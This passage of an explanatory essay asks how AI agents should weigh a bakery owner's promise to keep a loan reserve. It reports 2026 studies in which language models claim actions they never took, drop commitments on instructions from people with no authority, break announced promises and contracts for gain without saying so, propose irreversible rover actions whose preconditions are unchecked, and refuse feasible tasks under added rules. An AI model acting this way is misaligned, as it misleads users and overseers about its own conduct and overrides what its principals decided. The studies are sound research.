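The recipient guesses because it has a probability for only one date, so the provider can help by giving probabilities for more dates. In another test from 2020, the provider moved around a ring of four cells, one of which operated a gate that the recipient needed. The provider gave probabilities for the first step and the halfway point as well as the deadline. This sharply reduced the recipient's losses on maintenance commitments. It made less difference on achievement commitments, where losses were already low.

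Committing to more dates leaves the provider less free to change its plans. Zhang and colleagues describe a rover that commits to leaving an area by a deadline and learns along the way which rocks are worth sampling. If it only has to meet the deadline, it can change its route after every reading. Each additional date it commits to rules out some of those changes.

An agent can ask the owner how likely the $60,000 is to be intact at month 36, and also when the new shop opens, after its first winter and at month 18. Her answers are still only talk, but they show when she thinks the money will be at risk. If she says the first winter worries her, the agent can look at whether the shop could open in spring. If she turns the answers into promises, she could no longer spend $20,000 of the money on a bargain second-hand oven in month 10 and put the money back by month 30.

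### Balances that fall and recover

That oven purchase breaks the proofs' assumption that the state changes at most once. Under this assumption, a full account in month 36 would prove that the money had been there throughout, but a real owner could have emptied it in month 2 and refilled it in month 35. Zhang and colleagues suggest treating repeated changes as a sequence of commitments, to maintain, then to achieve, then to maintain again. They expect their results to hold for each commitment, but leave the proof to future work.

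They also assume that the recipient is never better off with the door closed, and that the provider does no more than it promised. The second assumption is less restrictive than it sounds, because a provider that bears the cost of keeping a door open has no reason to do so for longer than it must. A more important difference from the bakery is that the walker sees the gate at every step and can change direction. An agent that has given its advice and can't see the account can't do that, so the owner has to check the account.

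Telang and colleagues address recovery directly. In their version, once the antecedent holds, the debtor is committed to keeping a condition true until some event ends the commitment. For example, a gardener might commit to keeping a lawn green until the end of the year if the client pays. If the lawn turns brown in July, he has to restore it, but he violates the commitment only if the lawn is brown and he no longer expects to make it green again. He can also water the lawn before it turns brown.

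The owner could make a promise of the same form, to keep $60,000 in the account until month 36 and, if the balance fell below that, to restore it within three months. That promise is easier to keep, but it leaves her exposed if a slump arrives before she has refilled the account.

### Thirty-six months in a row

The longer the period, the more likely an owner is to meet an achievement commitment and the less likely she is to meet a maintenance one. If she has a 10 percent chance of opening a reserve account in any given month, she has a 98 percent chance of opening one within 36 months, because she only has to succeed once, whereas she has to succeed every month to maintain the balance.

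If she leaves the money alone each month with probability *q*, and the months are independent, her chance of lasting *n* months is *q*ⁿ.

| Chance of holding in any one month | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 78% | 62% | 48% |
| 99% | 89% | 79% | 70% |
| 99.5% | 94% | 89% | 83% |

The loan breaks even for her if the promise has a 70 percent chance of being kept for the whole period, which requires a 99 percent chance each month. Few people could say whether their own monthly figure was 98 or 99 percent, so the agent should also ask about the whole period and check that the two answers agree.

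The right to refill the account makes her much more likely to keep the promise. Suppose she dips into the reserve in 2 percent of months but restores it within the agreed three months in 75 percent of those cases. Only 0.5 percent of months then lead to a lasting failure, and her chance of keeping the promise rises from 48 percent to about 83 percent.

In practice, monthly failures aren't independent. Owners differ in self-control, and failures cluster in downturns, when future benefits count for less. Suppose three owners in four have no slump and keep their promise with probability 99.5 percent every month. The fourth has the same probability except during a six-month slump, when it drops to 80 percent. Her chance of lasting all 36 months is 23 percent, compared with 83 percent for the others, so the group average is 68 percent. An agent that knew only the average monthly probability, 98.7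 percent, and treated the months as independent would estimate 62 percent.

Treating failures as independent gives too low a chance for the group, because it spreads failures evenly when they are concentrated among a few owners. But it gives far too high a chance for an owner in a slump, and that owner's chance is the one that matters for an emergency reserve.

A monthly figure from the first six months could also mislead, because the owner's resolve is fresh and her old van still runs. If the van is likely to need replacing in the third year, the early months make the promise look safer than it is.

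### Acting on an assumption

An agent that doesn't know whether the reserve will last can assume that it will, act, and replan if it doesn't. Or it can use *contingent planning*, which means working out beforehand what to do in each case. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of acting on unverified assumptions in simulations of a rover that repairs equipment on the Moon.

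In one mission, a power unit has failed, and the only good spare parts are in units that are still running. Removing a part permanently damages its connector, so the rover needs permission from Earth, which takes about five minutes to arrive. A rover that assumes the answer will be yes and removes the part can't undo the damage if the answer is no.

Huang and colleagues tested three rules for when the rover may act. The first, modelled on a planner called FF-Replan, lets the rover take any action unless it knows that one of the action's preconditions is false. In about 7 percent of 21,000 simulated missions with accurate sensors, the rover following this rule took an irreversible action with a false precondition. In most of the cases they replayed, nobody had ever checked the precondition. Under a stricter rule, the rover checks everything before every action. This prevented all such errors,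 but the typical mission took 1.5 times as long as the fastest successful one.

Under their own rule, the rover tries reversible actions assuming their preconditions hold, because a mistake only wastes time, but it checks every precondition before an irreversible action. It made no irreversible errors in the same number of missions, and the typical mission took 1.1 times as long as the fastest. In 58 more detailed runs, a language model did the planning. It proposed an irreversible action 19 times without having verified the preconditions, and the program that controlled the rover blocked the action each time.

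The owner can visit premises, apply for the loan and open a savings account on the assumption that all will go well, but she shouldn't sign a lease or guarantee a loan on that assumption. Huang and colleagues call an action irreversible if a rover can't get back to where it was using its own reversible actions, even if a visiting astronaut could repair the damage. By that test, the lease is irreversible for an owner who can't afford to buy her way out.

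But the rover's rule doesn't carry over completely. The agent can't verify in advance that the reserve will last until month 20, so if she had to have proof, she could never sign a lease. She can still prepare for the bad case while she has choices. Suppose the landlord would accept an early-termination clause for an extra $4,000, and using it would cut her loss from $70,000 to $25,000. With a 64 percent chance of holding the reserve, the average result of expanding would change from a $6,000 loss to a $6,200 gain, after paying for the clause.

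Contingent plans can become unmanageable. If the reserve can be intact or short in each of 36 months, there are almost 69 billion possible histories. If it stays short once it falls short, there are 37. The owner doesn't need a branch for each history, because what she should do next depends mostly on the present balance and the time left on the loan. A few triggers, each with a planned action, cover most cases. But the actions have to be possible when they are needed. If she waits until month 20 to make a new plan, the landlord has no reason to give her the clause.

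## How language models handle promises

The adviser in the bakery example is a language model, and experiments from 2026 show how such models treat promises. Most of these experiments concern promises that a model makes to its user or to another program, or that a supplier makes to a model. Researchers have hardly studied how models treat a user's promises to herself or to a lender, which are the kind the owner's loan depends on.

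### Promises an agent cannot keep

Suppose the owner asks the agent to keep an eye on her savings, and it replies, "I will check your reserve each quarter." *Empty Commitments* sets out a test for an AI agent's promises to its user, based on whether anything in the agent's set-up could carry them out. If nothing could, the promise was already empty when the agent made it.

A promise can fail in three ways. The agent may have no tool for the job, it may not be running when the job falls due, or the job may belong to someone it can't instruct, as in "a colleague will call you back". In an ordinary chat, the quarterly check fails in the first two ways, because the agent can't open the account and does nothing until the owner writes again. The study also counts it as a failure if a model reports an action it never took ("Done! Reminder set"), or promises a reminder and doesn't use the reminder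 tool it has.

The experiment tested models on 293 requests, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning", in five set-ups. One had no tools, another had basic ones such as a clock and a calculator, and the other three each added a scheduler, a memory that lasts between conversations or a way to pass requests to human staff. With no tools and no information about their limits, four small open models failed in 45.9 percent of replies. The automatic checker sometimes flagged replies that human annotators considered honest, but the failure rate was still at least 31.5 percent after allowing for all such false alarms.

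GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, failed in only 4.4 percent of replies under the same conditions. It usually said it couldn't do what the user wanted. It also judged every reply, including its own, so its true failure rate may be somewhat higher.

The study tested three fixes on the small models. The first gave the model facts about its set-up, such as that it runs only when the user writes. The second added instructions, such as never to promise a later action without scheduling it. The third ran the checker on each reply and had the model rewrite the ones that failed. Each fix can also make a model refuse requests it could have carried out.

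| Fix | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Needless refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | About 7% |
| Facts about the set-up | 25.0% | 14.7% | About 9% |
| Facts and orders | 5.3% | 10.4% | About 16% |
| Check and rewrite | 3.4% | 2.3% | About 8% |

Without tools, the models could not do anything users asked for, so every refusal was warranted. When the models had a scheduler, the instructions made them refuse to set reminders they could have set. Rewriting the reply worked best, but it only removed the bad promise and did not make the model schedule anything.

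An agent that promised the owner a quarterly check would need a scheduler, permission to read her account for 36 months and a way to reach her. An agent that scheduled a single check in January, rather than all twelve, would pass the study's test, which requires only a call to a suitable tool and doesn't compare the call with the promise. If any of the three requirements is missing, the agent should say so and suggest that she put four dates a year in her own calendar. If it has all three, it should promise to write to her every quarter, whether or not the balance has fallen, so that she knows a check has failed if no message arrives.

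### Who can call off the check

Suppose the agent has the access it needs and serves the whole bakery through a group chat. It has promised to warn the owner if the reserve falls below $45,000, and the bookkeeper later writes, "No need to watch that any more." The agent made the promise to the owner, so only she, or someone she has chosen to decide for her, can release the agent from it.

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested six models in simulated office chats. In each chat, the agent had promised a team member that it would do something once a condition was met, such as book a room when an agenda was final. Then somebody cancelled the request.

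Small models tended to carry out a promise even after the right person had cancelled it. Qwen3.5-9B did so in 69 percent of runs, usually having acknowledged the cancellation a few messages earlier. Larger models kept track of cancellations but accepted them from almost anyone. When a colleague with no authority to cancel told GPT-6.1 Sol directly to drop the promise, it did so in 83 percent of runs. It did so in every run when the message came from the team member's manager.

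Models mishandle promises for different reasons, so they need different remedies. A one-paragraph rule stating who may cancel a request led GPT-6.1 Sol to check with the team member in 98 percent of cases where somebody else tried to cancel. The same rule hardly helped the small models, which needed a record of which promises were still open. Most of the models that kept such a record stopped acting on cancelled promises, but without the rule they also recorded cancellations by people who had no right to make them. GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, handled 49 percent of cases fully correctly with the rule alone and 83 percent with the rule and the record.

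Some models also dropped promises that nobody had cancelled. Without the rule, GPT-6 Luna did so in 36 percent of runs and Qwen3.8-27B in 31 percent. Qwen's failures arose partly because one of the test's requests left out the text to be posted, so the model asked for it instead. These chats had at most 29 steps. A three-year watch on a reserve would give an agent far more opportunity to forget, so the promise should be stored in a scheduler rather than in the conversation.

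### Promises between agents

Models also make promises to other programs. If the owner let an agent deal with her flour supplier's agent, the bakery would be responsible for what her agent agreed to.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six simple games in which each player publicly announced what it would do before playing. In one game, five diners split a bill equally. A cheap dish costs $2 and gives $5 worth of pleasure, while an expensive one costs $8 and gives $10 worth. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each diner is $3 better off. If one diner announces the cheap dish but orders the expensive one, that diner is $6.80 better off and the other four are each $1.80 better off.

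Across all the games, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6 percent of cases. They did so in 73 percent of the cases where they could gain without harming the group, and in 38 percent of those where they could gain at its expense. In most cases, they didn't acknowledge in their written reasoning that they were going back on an announcement.

These figures are weak evidence of whether models keep promises of their own. The researchers chose every announcement, and each model read that it had made one. They instructed each model to maximise its payout, in a single round with no penalty for lying. Shi and colleagues argue that a model willing to abandon an assigned promise would probably abandon its own too. Vanberg's experiment suggests otherwise, since students kept their own promises more often than promises somebody else had made. Newer models have also replaced the nine tested,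 which include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann et al., 2026) tested more recent models over longer dealings. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol each played a caterer or its customer for 11 simulated weeks, under a contract that set out deliveries and payments. The other side was a program that kept to the contract unless the model broke it first. The models broke the contract in 16 to 90 percent of games, depending on the model and its role. A program designed to comply broke it in about 3 percent of games as the caterer.

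GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the customer, had the highest breach rate. It typically withheld the last payment once all the food had arrived, and ended up about 6 percent better off than the compliant program. The theory of self-enforcing agreements predicts that a party with no future dealings will do this. Inability to comply explains few of the breaches, since they were just as common under contracts that were easy to fulfil.

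The models were again told to do as well as they could for themselves, and they had not negotiated the contracts they carried out. When they were told not to break the contract first, or that the two sides would deal with each other again, the breach rate fell to between 3 and 13 percent. An owner who lets an agent pay her suppliers should therefore tell it to honour her contracts. If she tells it only to save as much cash as possible, it may hold back a payment she owes.

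In the same study, models negotiating contracts left out clauses for things going wrong unless instructed to include them. An agent that drafts the terms of the owner's reserve may need a similar instruction to state what happens if the balance falls short.

Letting models talk to each other can make their behaviour steadier without making it more honest. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small open models play simple games for ten rounds. Without messages, the models changed their action from one round to the next 64 percent of the time. When each could send a sentence before acting, that fell to 19 percent. Two of the four models account for most of the drop, because without messages they switched almost every round. Cooperation also rose. But the study did not compare the messages with what the models then did, and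 a model that promised to cooperate and cheated in every round would be perfectly steady by its measure.

### Suppliers that break their promises

An agent running a business has to decide which suppliers to believe. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models ¥100,000 each to run online shops for a simulated year. Of the 576 suppliers they could buy from, 152 were fraudulent. Some charged for memberships or promised discounts that never arrived. Others took payment in full and delivered only 60 to 70 percent of the goods, or sent defective stock.

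GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, finishing with about ¥1.43 million, but ranked 16th of 18 at avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 was best at avoiding fraud but made middling profits. A good overall result is therefore weak evidence that an agent judges promises well, since strong sales can make up for losses to dishonest suppliers.

The fraud score measures money lost, so it reflects both how well an agent spots false promises and how well it remembers who cheated it. An agent can also do well by happening to buy elsewhere. As the year went on, the software deleted the oldest parts of each agent's history, and the agent kept only what it had saved from them in up to 20 notes. An agent that made no note of a short delivery could believe the same supplier again in the autumn.

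*CoffeeBench* (2026) has a simpler setup that would suit a study of broken promises. Agents in a simulated coffee trade can buy from two farms, one that is reliable and one that is cheaper but often delivers late or short. Nobody tells the agents which is which. A researcher could count how many bad deliveries a buyer receives before it stops relying on the cheaper farm's promises.

In the catering study, models nearly always stopped carrying out their side of the contract once they had seen the other side break it, although Claude Opus 5 lost money as a caterer before it gave up. Reacting to a breach they have seen helps models deal with a supplier, whose failures are visible on delivery, but not with the owner's reserve.

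### What users say about themselves

Advice on the owner's loan depends on something she says about herself. The closest evidence comes from audits of investment advice, in which clients say how much risk they are willing to take.

In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) asked four GPT models to recommend portfolios for 1,000 invented clients whose age, income, savings and other details varied almost independently. They then fitted simple statistical models to find which details predicted the recommendations. For most of the GPT models, the client's stated risk tolerance carried 57 to 88 percent of the predictive weight. Income hardly mattered. For GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, the predictive weight was spread more widely.

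Relying on one answer can do harm because people don't always give the same one. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used a US survey that asked the same people the same question about risk in 2007 and 2009. In 2009, 41 percent chose a different answer. The researchers gave seven recent models the details of 800 of these households twice, changing only the answer to that question. The share of stocks the models recommended changed by 10 to 16 percentage points on average. Asking the models the identical question twice changed it by about 4 points at most.

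Statisticians have a standard way to discount an unreliable answer. It moves the estimate only part of the way from what the client's other details suggest towards what she said. If *r* is the correlation between people's first and second answers, and *s* is the share of the variation in answers that their other details explain, the fraction to move is

(*r* − *s*) ÷ (1 − *s*)

In the survey, *r* was 0.47 and *s* was 0.21, which gives 0.33. If a client's age and finances suggest a risk level of 2 on a four-point scale and she answers 3, the best estimate is about 2.3.

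The models discounted the answer much less than this. Bakshi and colleagues compared the models' normal advice with their advice after reading a note that answers to this question are very reliable. Five of the seven models responded to the answer about equally strongly with and without the note, so they already seemed to treat it as very reliable. Without the note, the two Claude models gave the answer 77 and 89 percent of the weight they gave it with the note. The comparison assumes that a model with the note responds as it would to an answer it fully believed. Nobody can check this assumption directly.

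Warning the models that the answer was unreliable had a bad side effect. The models then advised clients who had refused to take any risk to put 22 percent of their money in stocks, up from 4 percent. A clarifying question worked much better. In a scripted test, clients whose answer differed from their previous one were asked about the change. The swing in the advice fell from 33.5 points to 1.9 when clients said they had picked the wrong statement, and the models still adjusted the advice in full when clients said they had changed their minds.

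These audits are only indirect evidence about promises. Risk tolerance is a present attitude, and the client has some right to have her adviser act on it even if her age and income suggest otherwise. An owner who makes a promise about a reserve will either keep it or break it, and she has no similar right to have the agent predict that she will keep it. The clarifying question also worked because the clients in the script knew the right answer. The owner can say whether she means to leave the money alone, but she doesn't know what she will do when the van is for sale.

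A study of claims about present facts comes closer in one respect, because the people making the claims want a particular decision. In *The Follow-Up Effect*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined models that use verified records and the customer's own unverified account to approve or refuse requests such as refunds and insurance claims. Some models accepted customers' claims that the records didn't support, and most were more likely to do so when the claim came in a later message than when the same words were part of the request. One frontier model never accepted such claims. Telling the models that everything a customer writes is unverified largely solved the problem for most of them.

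If the same weakness extends to promises, an owner who answers the agent's doubts with "I really will keep it" could change its advice without giving it any new evidence. A receipt either exists or doesn't, and the company's rules determine what follows, but no record can show what the owner will do over the next three years. A model that is good at rejecting unsupported claims may therefore still be poor at judging promises.

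### A direct test

A search in December 2026 found no study that measures how far models discount a user's or borrower's promise, either in conversation or when the model is running a real or simulated business. Such a study would not be hard to run. A researcher could give a model four versions of the bakery case that differ only in what they reveal about the owner's future conduct. For each version, the model would estimate the chance that she still has the reserve after 36 months and say whether she should sign.

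The table shows what well-judged answers would be, using the figures from the earlier examples. For the last version, it assumes that 20 percent of owners who keep their reserves have a record of spending their savings, compared with 60 percent of owners who don't.

| Version | What the model reads | Chance she keeps the reserve | Sign, if she needs 70%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise absent | She has $60,000 in savings | 60% | No |
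| Promise stated | She also promises to leave it alone for 36 months | 64% | No |
| Backed by evidence | She promises, and last month she moved the money to a separate account unprompted | About 90% | Yes |
| Contradicted by history | She promises, but she spent her savings in two of the last three years | 37% | No |

The difference between the first two answers measures how strongly the model treats a promise as evidence. If its estimate rises from 60 to 85 percent, the odds rise from 1.5 to about 5.7, a likelihood ratio of 3.8. That is higher than the ratio for any promise in the laboratory experiments with people, including promises that people paid to make.

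The version with evidence tests for the opposite mistake, distrusting everybody. A model that did this would give the right advice in the other three cases but would turn away an owner with good evidence. A fifth version, with the account but no promise, would show whether the model wrongly counts the promise at full weight on top of the account.

The study should record both the estimate and the recommendation, because a model could put the chance at 64 percent and still recommend signing. The version without a promise should contain a neutral sentence of the same length, so that extra text alone can't explain a difference. Each version should run several times to show how much the answers vary randomly. In some runs, the promise should come after the model has expressed doubt, since the study of unverified claims found that timing matters.

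The comparison would need more than a few bakeries. If a model's estimates vary by about 10 points from case to case for reasons unrelated to the promise, the average difference between two versions over 200 cases would have a standard error of about 1 point. That is precise enough to distinguish a 4-point rise from both no rise and a 25-point rise.

The percentages in the table are illustrative, so the test would show whether a model's answers are consistent with those assumptions, but not whether the answers are accurate. To test accuracy, the researcher would need cases with known outcomes, such as records of borrowers who consolidated their debts and promised not to run up their credit cards again. The researcher could also use a simulated business, where the designers decide how often each supplier keeps its word. They could set one supplier to deliver on time in 64 percent of cases,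 have it promise on-time delivery every time, and see how much backup stock the agent orders from other suppliers.

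## What advisers are allowed to assume

Investment advisers, accountants and lawyers have to rely on what their clients tell them, and their professional rules set out when they may do so without checking. Under these rules, an investment adviser could accept a promise like the bakery owner's, an accountant probably could not count on it, and a lawyer could use it after labelling it as an assumption.

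### Relying on clients unless something is plainly wrong

Before an EU investment firm recommends an investment, it must judge whether the investment suits the client. Articles 54 and 55 of Delegated Regulation 2017/565 govern how it does this. Under Article 55, the firm may rely on what the client tells it, unless the information is "manifestly out of date, inaccurate or incomplete" and the firm knows this or "ought to be aware" of it. The firm also may not discourage clients from giving it information. The quoted wording is from the British version on Better Regulation, a legal database.

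Under this rule, an adviser could believe the owner when she says she has $60,000 in savings, but he could not rely on a two-year-old statement as proof of today's balance. The word "manifestly" leaves room for argument in less obvious cases. EU insurance rules use the same phrase. EIOPA's *Information being "manifestly out of date" in suitability/appropriateness assessment* records a 2018 request to the EU's insurance regulator for guidance on whether there is an appropriate time period. A single period would make little sense because it would have to cover both bank balances, which can be out of date within a day, and dates of birth, which never are.

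An adviser could avoid seeing warning signs by not looking for them. The phrase "ought to be aware" limits how far advisers can rely on not having looked, and Article 54 also requires firms to take reasonable steps to ensure that information from clients is reliable, such as checking their answers for obvious inconsistencies. So an agent that has read three years of bank statements can't ignore what they show and rely on the owner's word instead.

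The rule works less well for promises. "I will leave the money alone for three years" is not out of date or inaccurate on the day the owner says it, so the rule gives the adviser no reason to question it. In the earlier example, 32 of the 89 owners who made that promise later spent their reserves, and an adviser following the rule could have accepted all of their promises. The rule mainly settles who is to blame if a client gives wrong information, not how likely she is to do what she says.

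### Counting plans only if they will probably work

US accounting rules are stricter about plans. Under ASC 205-40, a standard from the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a company's managers must assess in every reporting period whether it will be able to pay its debts over the following year (whether it is a *going concern*). According to BDO's *Going Concern Assessments*, managers first ignore any plan they have not fully implemented by the date they issue the accounts. If that leaves substantial doubt about the company's survival, they may count a plan only if it is "probable" that they will carry it out effectively and "probable" that it will solve the problem.

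WilmerHale's *FASB Issues New Going Concern Standard* explains that "probable" here means "likely to occur". Morgan Lewis' *FASB Defines Management's Going Concern Assessment and Disclosure Responsibilities* (2014) adds that management or the board must have approved the plan. Even if the plan removes the doubt, the company must describe the original problem in the notes to its accounts.

IAS Plus' *Heads Up — FASB issues ASU on going concern* reports that some commenters on the proposal put "probable" above 70 percent, though the term's definition, "likely to occur," includes no percentage.

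An agent could apply the same two steps to the second shop. It would first leave out the owner's promise and find that she loses $70,000 if she expands and spends the reserve. It would then ask whether she will probably keep the promise. The estimate is 64 percent, so she is more likely to keep it than not, but that is too low if "probably" means 70 percent. If she had opened a separate account unprompted, the estimate would be 90 percent and the promise would count, provided that $60,000 is enough. Approval adds little in her case because she is the only manager.

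This is a much better test for a promise, but an agent should not copy it exactly, because a plan can pass both parts and still be a poor bet. A plan with a 75 percent chance of being carried out, and a 75 percent chance of working if it is, has only a 56 percent chance of success. The agent should multiply the two probabilities and compare the result with the break-even probability.

That break-even figure is also 70 percent for the bakery, but only because of the sums at stake. If spending the reserve would cost the owner $10,000 instead of $70,000, she would need only a 25 percent chance of holding it, and a fixed threshold of 70 percent would lead her to turn down a good investment.

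The accounting test also covers only the next year. An owner with a 98 percent chance of leaving the money alone in any month has a 78 percent chance of lasting 12 months, which would count as probable, and a 48 percent chance of lasting 36. The short horizon is enough for managers because they repeat the assessment at every reporting date, but an agent that advises once has to consider the whole loan.

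### Stating the assumption

When a business deal closes, a lawyer for one side often gives the other side a letter of legal conclusions, called a closing opinion. It might say, for example, that the borrower has the power to take out the loan. Klimko (2018), writing for a committee of Michigan lawyers, attached a national statement of how lawyers prepare these opinions. The South Carolina Bar has published a shorter set of principles, under which lawyers may rely on factual assumptions, and also on information from other people unless they know it to be "false or unreliable". Information may be unreliable if it looks irregular or comes from an inappropriate source.

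The owner is the right person for an agent to ask about her own intentions, but she is a poor source on whether the landlord's builders will finish by March, because she can only repeat what the landlord told her.

Lawyers may rely on information unless they know it is bad, whereas an investment firm loses that right if it ought to have known. The South Carolina principles also do not expect lawyers to question their colleagues or search the firm's records, unless they recognise that a particular person or file is likely to have something they need. That seems fair to a busy law firm, but an agent that can search its earlier conversations with the owner in seconds would have a weak excuse for not doing so, provided she has allowed it to use them.

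An assumption can also be too broad. The SEC's *Legality and Tax Opinions in Registered Offerings*, a staff bulletin on the opinions that accompany a share offering, objects to assumptions that assume away the question at issue. Similarly, under a rule that PCAOB, the US regulator of auditors, has since replaced, an auditor could not treat a lawyer's letter as persuasive evidence if it was in effect limited to circumstances that did not apply to the transaction.

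Telling an owner "This loan is sound, assuming you hold the reserve" has much the same fault. She mostly needs to know whether she will hold it, and if she won't, the advice doesn't apply to her loan.

Tax lawyers face this question more often than most advisers, because the tax on a deal can depend on what the company does afterwards. A New York State Bar Association report on tax opinions has separate parts on representations and on assumptions about "facts and future conduct". Representations are at least some evidence because they come from the client, while assumptions are not evidence because the lawyer supplies them.

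Disclosing an assumption works in a business deal because the person who reads the letter usually has a lawyer too, who can doubt the assumption and ask for a guarantee. But the bakery owner is both the source of the assumption and its only reader. She already thinks she will hold the reserve, so she learns nothing when the agent tells her it has assumed she will.

The table applies each test to four versions of her case.

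| What the agent knows | No red flag | Probably kept, and enough | Disclosed assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| She promises to hold the reserve | Accept | Don't count it (64%) | Allowed |
| She also funded a separate account unprompted | Accept | Count it (90%), if $60,000 is enough | Allowed |
| She promises, but spent her savings in two of the last three years | Ask about those years first | Don't count it (37%) | Doubtful, as her word may be unreliable |
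| She promises, but has already agreed to buy a van with the money | Reject | Don't count it | Not allowed |

All three tests catch the last case, in which the agent knows the promise is false. The plain promise in the top row is the hard and common case, and only the accounting test stops the agent from relying on it.

### Why facts and future conduct differ

In the English case *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), the directors of a company borrowed from the public, saying they would spend the money on improving the business, including horses and vans, when they really meant to pay off pressing debts. They argued that they had only described their plans. Lord Justice Bowen answered that a man's state of mind is a fact, just like "the state of his digestion", and the court held the directors liable for deceit.

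The owner's promise therefore contains a statement of intention and a prediction. "I intend to leave the $60,000 alone" is true or false on the day she says it, and she knows better than anyone which it is. An agent can reasonably believe her unless something looks wrong, as an investment adviser would. "I will leave it alone" depends on things that have not happened yet, including what she will want in the eighth month. Knowing her own mind today gives her only a modest advantage in predicting that, so the agent should apply the accounting test to the prediction.

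The owner can, however, carry out part of her promise before she signs. Accountants count a plan in the first step of their test once managers have fully implemented it. If she has already put $45,000 in an account that requires a month's notice for withdrawals, the agent no longer has to predict whether she will set up the account, only whether she will give notice.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

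On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, around five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Honesty includes being truthful about uncertainty. Supporting human agency means helping people to understand, choose and act for themselves.

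Some of the guidance applies to claims that a model can't verify. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) say that the August version of the Model Spec clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese comparison of the August and October versions, reports that GPT must now distinguish what a user said from what it has inferred. For the bakery, "she told me she will hold the reserve" is what the owner said, and "she will hold the reserve" is an inference. An agent that kept the two apart would avoid the worst mistake, which is to treat the inference as something the owner said.

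The Spec also tells models to approach questions objectively by default. As Newsroom America explains, users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one to give them an answer it thinks they would like. If the owner writes, "Assume I keep the reserve and work out the cash flow", the agent can do that and label the result as based on her assumption. It should not make that assumption for her just because she sounds keen on the loan.

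The Spec's closest example to a promise about future conduct involves dessert. A user asks the model not to let them order sweets on impulse, then later asks it to order a lava cake. According to 日本時事新聞, the Spec treats both ordering the cake immediately and flatly refusing as violations. The model should ask whether the user means to make an exception or would rather wait a little before deciding.

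Suppose the owner's agent can make payments for her, and in the eighth month she tells it to use the reserve to buy the van. By analogy, it should remind her of her plan, ask whether she means to make an exception, and then do what she decides. Strotz could not say whether a person's earlier or later wishes should count. OpenAI's answer is that the agent should follow the later wish after reminding the person of the earlier one.

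This is reasonable for a cake. It is less clearly right for the reserve, because by the eighth month she has signed a lease and a personal guarantee that made sense only with the $60,000 in reserve. She could have told the agent at the start to insist on a week's delay, and an agent that respects her choices should respect that one too. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases, and the cake example is open to that criticism.

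Mowshowitz also quotes a passage saying that a model may point out that someone could come to regret an angry email, but should not treat its prediction of their eventual choice "as a decision the user has already made". So an agent that expects the owner to spend the reserve can tell her so, but should not refuse to help with the loan as though she had already spent it. The passage does not cover how to make such a prediction.

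In September 2025, OpenAI compared agents that act to consultants who agree with the client on permitted actions, intermediate goals and costs. The October version of its guidance, as 日本時事新聞 describes it, requires an agent to get explicit, specific permission before causing side effects that burden the user far more than the request naturally implies. An agent told to "get the second shop going" would surely need that permission before accepting a loan that puts the owner's house at risk.

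None of this guidance gives a method for judging how likely a user is to keep her word. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. In the audits of investment advice, most models gave too much weight to what clients said about themselves, which suggests that a general instruction to be honest about uncertainty may not be enough.

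### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the principles and rules of action in the Model Spec. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should express neither more nor less confidence than it has, respect people's choices, including ones it would not make itself, and lean towards their autonomy when a legal activity endangers only them. The bakery loan mostly fits the last description, though the owner's family and staff would also suffer if it went wrong.

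Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to. For claims it can't check, Anthropic's constitution suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would be best across all of them.

Anthropic's concern there is mostly with people who might misuse an answer, but the method also suits promises well. If the agent tells all 89 owners who promise to hold a reserve to sign, and they do, 57 gain $30,000 each and 32 lose $70,000 each. Together they lose $530,000, or about $6,000 each, which is the expected loss for one owner with a 64 percent chance of keeping the promise. The imagined crowd is a reference class. Anthropic does not appear to apply the method to users' future conduct, so a model would have to make that step itself.

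### Whether AI agents owe duties of care and loyalty

Human advisers often owe their clients legal duties and also follow professional rules. A *duty of care* requires the adviser to be reasonably competent and diligent, and a *duty of loyalty* requires them to put the client's interests ahead of their own.

An AI agent can't owe a legal duty in the ordinary sense. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, not as legal agents. The question is therefore what the company behind the program owes.

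Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024) that the law should judge AI programs by objective standards of conduct, because the programs have no intentions, and should hold the people and companies that use them responsible. EU investment law already does something similar. Under Article 54, a firm that gives advice through an automated system is as responsible for the suitability of that advice as a firm that employs human advisers.

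A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that travellers could claim a discounted bereavement fare after flying. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found that the airline owed the passenger a duty of care and ordered it to pay compensation.

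The airline case was easy in one respect, because the chatbot had misstated the airline's own current policy. An agent that tells an owner to "sign, provided you hold the reserve" states nothing false. To find the company behind the agent negligent, a court would have to decide what a competent adviser would have assumed about the owner's conduct, which means choosing between the same tests that arise under the professional rules.

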